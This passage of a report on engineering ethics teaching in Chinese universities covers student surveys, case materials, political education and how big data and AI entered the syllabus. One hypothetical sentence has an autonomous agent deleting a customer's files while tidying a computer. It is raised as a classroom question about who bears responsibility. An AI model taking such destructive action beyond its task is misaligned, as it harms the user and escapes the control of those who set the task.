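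About 136 students reported taking a compulsory course. Even if all of them were professional master's students, at least 18 of the 154 students in that group did not report one. Some of those may have been new students who had not reached the course, or may have ticked the wrong category. To show how well the university was complying with the requirement, Fan and Li would have had to break the answers down by degree and year.

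They also used a regression, which estimates the link between one factor and an outcome while holding the other factors constant. Better results were most strongly linked to teachers' practical experience of engineering (coefficient 0.253) and the ethical atmosphere at the university (0.236). Teacher training came third, at 0.135. Course teaching methods had no significant effect.

Professional master's students reported more improvement than doctoral students (a coefficient of 0.201), but the difference almost disappeared (0.001) once Fan and Li accounted for teaching and the other factors. This would make sense if the quality of teaching mattered more than the type of degree. However, the students rated their own improvement in the same questionnaire as their teachers and university. Students who are generally satisfied tend to rate everything highly, which may explain much of the model's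 very close fit.

### Lectures, cases and teachers

Some students in Wuhan found the teaching dull and unvarying, and students at E University found that the same form of group work in every class became monotonous. In *价值、情境、协同*, an article from Southwest University in Chongqing, Qiao Yan, Yu Ling and colleagues also criticise one-way lecturing in the ethics course for professional degrees. Fan and Li want classes of no more than 30 students in place of large lectures. Because the course is compulsory for every professional master's student, this would be expensive and require many more teachers.

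Other remedies keep the class together but give students more to do. The Beijing Institute of Technology holds debating competitions in its ethics classes, based on simulated engineering situations. Feng Lei, Shi Huancong and Zhao Dapeng (2022), in *新工科背景下“工程伦理”课程思政教改实践探索*, propose mock public hearings. They start from the view that universities have pushed ethics teaching hard in recent years with poor results. A hearing, unlike a lecture, would at least make students defend a position before people with other interests.

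The cases are another problem. Students at E University said that some were out of date, easy to find online and mostly foreign. Software students in Wuhan complained that nothing in the course concerned their field. Their complaint is reasonable, because both the ethical questions and students' views differ between fields. Most materials students said engineers are not responsible for accidents that happen within normal technical limits, while most students in other subjects said they are at least partly responsible. A teacher who used only cases about bridges and dams would probably miss such differences.

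Qiao and colleagues recommend a library of Chinese cases that increase in difficulty, from professional conduct to national strategy. Any such library, including the one the steering committee had planned, needs constant additions, or students will find the same accidents in it every year.

Better cases also require teachers who understand both engineering and ethics. Xiao and Liu doubt that a university can create such a course simply by adding the aims of engineering teaching to those of ethics teaching. Fan and Li's interviews at E University suggested that the ethics teachers had too little experience of engineering projects and that none had worked in industry. In the questionnaire, however, students rated their teachers' practical experience 4.07 out of 5. Students may be poor judges of this, or the interviewees may have been unusually critical.

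Dalian contributed to this debate through New Engineering (新工科), a government programme to reform engineering degrees. *‘New Engineering Education’ in Chinese Higher Education* (Zhuang and Xu, 2018) places the programme in the period after China joined the Washington Accord. In 2020 the Ministry of Education approved a project under the programme for Wang Qian to study the ethical awareness of new engineers and the professional standards they should meet. According to Fan and Li, Wang holds that teachers should pay attention to technical questions in engineering and that Chinese engineers should seek agreement on moral standards with colleagues at home and abroad. In 2022 he and Liu Hongzuo published an article on ethics for New Engineering students.

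The project's title is almost identical to the theme of the teaching salon at Dalian's humanities school, so the salon was probably part of the same work. Wang's emphasis on technical questions is a sensible response to the complaint about teachers, particularly from a philosopher. Common standards would also give teachers specific material to teach, but neither this nor Wang's approach would give philosophers experience on construction sites.

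### Ethics and political education

Chinese universities also require political theory, and they disagree about how closely to tie ethics to it. Many reformers complain that the two are too separate. Qiao and colleagues describe political and professional teaching as "two skins" that do not join, and want to build socialist core values and patriotism into the ethics course. Feng and colleagues want political theory teachers, engineering teachers and student counsellors to work together. At E University, almost everyone Fan and Li interviewed denied that political courses such as "dialectics of nature" dealt with engineering ethics.

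Shanghai Polytechnic University has made much progress in combining them. Li and Zheng, who work in its Party department for postgraduates, describe a module on the professional spirit of "model workers", as the state titles outstanding employees. Model workers also lecture and mentor students. One of them is Bao Qifan, known as the "king of grabs" for his work on cargo-handling equipment. Li and Zheng argue that the model workers' example makes abstract principles concrete and gives the course a clear political direction, so that teachers avoid a false neutrality about values.

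Model workers can show students what care and persistence look like in a real job. They are less obviously suited to teaching students how to disagree with a superior, because the state honours them for devotion to their work, whereas an engineer in a difficult case may have to refuse an instruction or expose a superior's mistake. In the Wuhan survey, 92% of students agreed that engineers should report a safety problem to their superior first. This is normally good advice, but a course must also prepare students for a superior who does nothing.

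Li and Zheng report that employers were satisfied with 94.64% of the university's 2015 graduates and 95.04% of those from 2016. The difference is tiny, and general satisfaction does not measure ethics, since an employer may be satisfied with an engineer who never raises objections. Their interviews with graduates in independent environmental monitoring are more relevant. These graduates often faced conflicting pressure from the public, the government and the companies they were testing. They said that both the model workers and the ethics teaching helped them put public safety first, though this is their own account of their conduct, given to their former university.

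## How artificial intelligence entered the teaching

The steering committee did not mention artificial intelligence in its model syllabus of August 2016. The closest topic was information and big data, covered in chapter 10 of the textbook, and teachers who wanted to discuss AI had to begin there.

### Following data from collection to use

In the committee's syllabus, the main idea of chapter 10 is that data has a life cycle, much as a chemical product does in chapter 8. Developers acquire data, process it, share it, mine it for patterns, present the results and distribute them for use. The committee describes these stages as interlocking loops. For example, a shop that uses purchase records to recommend goods gains new records whenever a customer follows a recommendation.

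The committee teaches that every stage raises ethical problems, and that neglecting them has already led to injuries, financial losses, damaged reputations and weaker trust across society. Following the data from stage to stage can also reveal a harm that nobody would notice at a single stage. For example, a bus company needs journey records to plan its routes. If it shares them with an advertiser that holds shopping records, the combined data may suggest that a passenger has cancer, although neither company asked about it.

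The syllabus does not match particular problems to particular stages. Most of the chapter covers the problems one at a time, beginning with digital identity. People can act online under names that others cannot connect with them, so they may feel less responsible for what they do. On privacy, the committee is concerned that commercial uses of data increasingly reach into personal life. It wants students to understand the ethics of privacy thoroughly (three stars) but to have only a basic knowledge of the law (one star).

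Data rights are a harder problem because there is no settled way to divide the gains from data, which an organisation may first control exclusively, then share with partners and finally open to the public. Students consider who owns data and how to prevent its abuse or monopoly. The chapter also covers data security, the "digital divide" between people who are rich and poor in information, and how the powers of governments that rely on big data may conflict with private rights.

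To deal with these problems, the committee lists safety, responsibility, freedom, equality, fairness, justice and frugality. It does not explain frugality, which may mean collecting no more data than a task needs. The committee says data specialists have a duty to put the public first in business decisions as well as technical ones.

One of the two exercises is about personalised recommendation, in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to choose what to show them. Students find a recent example, discuss it in terms of data rights, digital identity and privacy, and then explain how a company could run such a service reasonably and lawfully. The other exercise asks what rules should govern research on big data and whether researchers should publish their data. Recommendation systems commonly use machine learning, so the first exercise is related to AI, but students discuss what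 happens to the customer's data, not how the system makes its choices.

### From big data to artificial intelligence

Ge Qi's course outline at the Southern University of Science and Technology assigns the 2019 second edition of the textbook. The tenth session of the course is on "big data and artificial intelligence". The first twelve sessions follow the twelve chapters of the first edition in order, mostly with the same titles. The main changes are in the tenth and the twelfth, which adds genetic engineering to biomedicine. A thirteenth session, on engineering ethics in a global perspective, is new.

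Ge's outline follows the order of the book so closely that the new titles probably come from the second edition, which would mean that AI entered the national textbook in 2019. But teachers at the university do adapt the material, so Ge may have added AI independently. Hu Qi's outline, for example, assigns the 2016 edition but includes marine and materials engineering, which have no chapters of their own in that edition. In both Hu's and Tang Bin's outlines, the session on data is titled "information security and big data", without AI. Ge's outline is undated, so on its own it shows only that AI reached this course in 2019 or later.

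Even Ge's course spends little time on AI. If its 13 sessions divide the 16 hours equally, big data and AI together get about an hour and a quarter. Hu's course has eight sessions, so the one on data gets about two hours, but that session's title doesn't mention AI. The 2016 edition has a chapter on big data but none on AI, and Soochow University's syllabus still assigned it to robotics undergraduates, who would probably work with AI.

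### Applying the method to an AI system

The clearest example of an AI system in the teaching is the question on self-driving cars in the Wuhan examination, though the published results do not show which principles students applied to the cars. No worked AI case comparable to the Uchangi dam case has been found in the textbook, the 2022 casebook from the same press or Dalian's courses.

The committee's standards may make AI cases difficult to write. Under its rules for case writers, a case should be typical of its field, not be a one-off event in China, and rest on verifiable facts. If it involves company secrets, the company must agree and the writer must hide its name. These rules are sensible for a bridge collapse with an official investigation, but with a new AI product, the company may hold most of the evidence, and nobody may yet know whether a failure is typical.

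As a hypothetical example that does not come from a course, suppose a class applies chapter 10 to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text. The parties would include the company, the people who wrote the training text, the users, and other firms that build products on the model.

At the acquisition stage, students would ask whether the writers knew that a company might use their text in this way. They would ask the same about users, who may type in medical details or an employer's secrets. Processing involves choices about what to remove, such as home addresses. Sharing is a problem because DeepSeek has published its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If a model has memorised somebody's personal details, the company can correct its own version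 but cannot recall the copies.

Training corresponds roughly to the mining stage, since the program picks up patterns in the text, including prejudices. At the presentation stage, the user sees a fluent answer, often with no indication of where it came from. When people use the answer, its quality matters most to those who cannot check it, which makes the digital divide relevant.

The class could then ask, as in the recommendation exercise, how the company should run the service. The chapter's principles conflict here. Publishing the model's weights serves equality, because a poor university can use the same model as a rich company, but it is worse for safety, because nobody can withdraw a harmful version. A student would have to decide which principle matters more for this model, and could reasonably want to know first how much personal information it had memorised.

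The method is less useful for some other problems that chatbots cause. If a chatbot invents the dose of a medicine, a patient may come to harm even though everyone handled the data properly. An autonomous agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, raises a further difficulty because it acts as well as supplying information. If an agent deleted a customer's files while tidying a computer, for example, the class would have to divide responsibility between the developer, the firm that offered the agent and the person who gave it the task. Chapter 2 of the textbook, on risk and responsibility, is a better starting point for that than chapter 10.

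### National policies and university courses

Two national policies have called for universities to teach related subjects. The first, from 2020, concerns the training of AI graduate students at "Double First-Class" universities, which the state has selected for extra support. According to Hao He's *Engineering Ethics Curriculum Development from an Engineering Philosophy Perspective* (2026), it calls for stronger education in the ethics of AI research. It also promotes "AI+X" programmes, which combine AI with another discipline, and encourages universities and companies to jointly set up practical training sites.

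The second policy is the 2022 opinions on the governance of science and technology ethics. Hao He writes in one part of his paper that the opinions make the subject a required course, but elsewhere he describes the subject only as a core component of education for students in relevant disciplines. The latter is a weaker requirement, because a university could meet it without a separate course. The opinions also promote ethical review and oversight throughout the research process.

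Neither policy is specifically about engineering ethics. Research ethics covers, for example, whether scientists may use a set of medical records, while an engineer may have to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The policies also cannot explain why AI was added to the textbook if that happened in 2019, before either policy existed. The steering committee's broader April 2026 wording may affect this course more, since it seems to leave room for a university to offer a course on AI.

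To compare policy with teaching, Hao He, a master's student in education at Beijing Foreign Studies University, collected 34 syllabuses from 12 universities in 2025, together with teaching materials and student assignments. He also interviewed three teachers and nine students, who ranged from undergraduates to doctoral candidates in fields that included robotics, cybersecurity and AI. He and an industry expert separately sorted passages in a sample of the documents by theme, and agreed on 87% of the sample.

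Hao He found that the courses relied on classic cases, repeatedly using the *Challenger* disaster, and gave limited attention to AI and gene editing. Teachers used some Chinese projects, such as the South-to-North Water Diversion, but tended to describe them without much analysis. A cybersecurity student complained that the course rarely dealt with bias in recommendation algorithms or the limits of data privacy. Data privacy is a main topic of chapter 10 of the national textbook, but that does not guarantee that a teacher will spend time on it.

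A master's student in AI described a more basic difficulty. After studying utilitarianism in detail on the course, the student still did not know whether to use an open-source dataset that gave excellent results but might have come from a doubtful source. The questions in Chapter 10 about who supplied the data and what they had agreed to would give this student a place to start. They would not settle how much doubt about a source is too much, and a class would need to practise on several such datasets to learn to judge that.

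The teachers had trouble with AI for different reasons. One, who had a doctorate in philosophy, could not explain the technical reasons a particular algorithm made bias worse, so the ethical discussion stayed shallow. Another, an engineer, could identify the risks in a design but found it hard to organise a discussion around ethical theories. The engineer also said that when planners needed room for courses on new technology, they often cut "soft" subjects such as engineering ethics first. The growth of AI in the curriculum could therefore reduce the time for discussing its ethics. The 2018 rule only partly protects the course, because it does not set the number of hours.

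Hao He proposes keeping a compulsory core course and adding ethics to specialist courses, workshops on new technology and practical projects. One computer science student similarly wanted students designing a robot to assess how its operation affected workers' safety and mental health, and whether it might exclude anyone, instead of writing a book report on robot ethics. This approach would suit AI particularly well, since a teacher of machine learning could show how bias enters a model and a philosopher could join the discussion of what to do about it.

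The study has limits as evidence about AI. Hao He chose universities and courses to cover new fields, including AI, which makes the thin coverage more striking. But he does not report how many of the 34 syllabuses mention AI, and he does not name the universities, so it is unclear whether Dalian is among them. He also selected only courses that had "engineering ethics" in the title or listed it as a learning outcome. Students might be learning about AI ethics in separate courses that this definition could exclude.

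In the examples he reports, students and teachers spoke of recommendation algorithms, datasets and robots. They did not mention generative models, which produce text, images or other material, or autonomous agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. Ge's session on AI may cover generative models, but this is not clear from its title. The Wuhan examination covered self-driving cars, which are autonomous machines, but their designers decide in advance how they should respond to danger. There is no comparable evidence that engineering ethics courses have dealt with chatbots or autonomous agents.

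### Dalian's research on AI

Dalian's philosophers have studied some of these missing subjects. Li Lun, the dean of the humanities school, directs the big data and AI centre at Dalian University of Technology, and Wang Xianwen is his deputy. The centre's staff work on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of new technologies.

Li has also studied the subject of chapter 10 in a major national research project on the ethical limits to how organisations extract value from information. One result is *Beyond "Reverse Adaptation"* (2025), which he wrote with Liu Mengdi, a doctoral student in philosophy at Dalian. Li and Liu argue that algorithms give people convenient, personal advice but also obscure what those people originally wanted. They say that people gradually adapt to the algorithm without noticing, and that cultural innovation and people's connections with one another suffer. They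 call for an attitude to algorithms that starts from what a good life requires.

This argument would add something to the recommendation exercise. A video service could protect its users' data, respect their ownership of it and obtain their consent, and still slowly change what they want to watch. Students who looked only at data rights, identity and privacy would find nothing wrong. An opponent could reply that friends, teachers and newspapers also change people's tastes, so Li and Liu need to explain why adapting to an algorithm is worse. Part of their answer is that people adapt without noticing and end up in fragmented worlds that they do not share with others. A class could look for evidence for and against the claim that recommendation systems do this.

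Wang Qian came to AI through his interest in Chinese thought. Dalian University of Technology's list of his articles, *Paper Publications*, includes one from 2019 on the value of "thinking with the heart" in the age of AI and one from 2021 on whether AI will ever think this way. The Chinese word *xin* means both heart and mind, so the phrase suggests thought that involves feeling as well as calculation. He and his Dalian colleague Yu Xue have also written about relations between humans and machines, using a philosophy of organism that draws on Chinese culture. In 2019 he co-wrote a more practical article comparing legal problems of AI.

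Yu's own work is closer to engineering. She published an article on the design ethics of AI in 2020, and since 2022 she has led a national project on the ethical governance of AI, with Wang Qian among the participants. The project concerns experimental methods for controlling problems in advance and was due to finish in June 2025. Zhang Wei, another philosopher at Dalian, lists an article on responsibility in generative AI from the perspective of the body, which is the clearest sign that anyone in the group has taken up generative models.

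None of this research shows that Dalian's engineering students have studied AI ethics. The closest topic in Fan and Li's account of the university's courses is privacy. Some doctoral students in philosophy have taken part in the research, including Liu, who wrote the article on algorithms with Li. To show that the research had also reached engineering students, Dalian would need to publish evidence such as a course outline with a session on AI, a reading list or a case that students had discussed.
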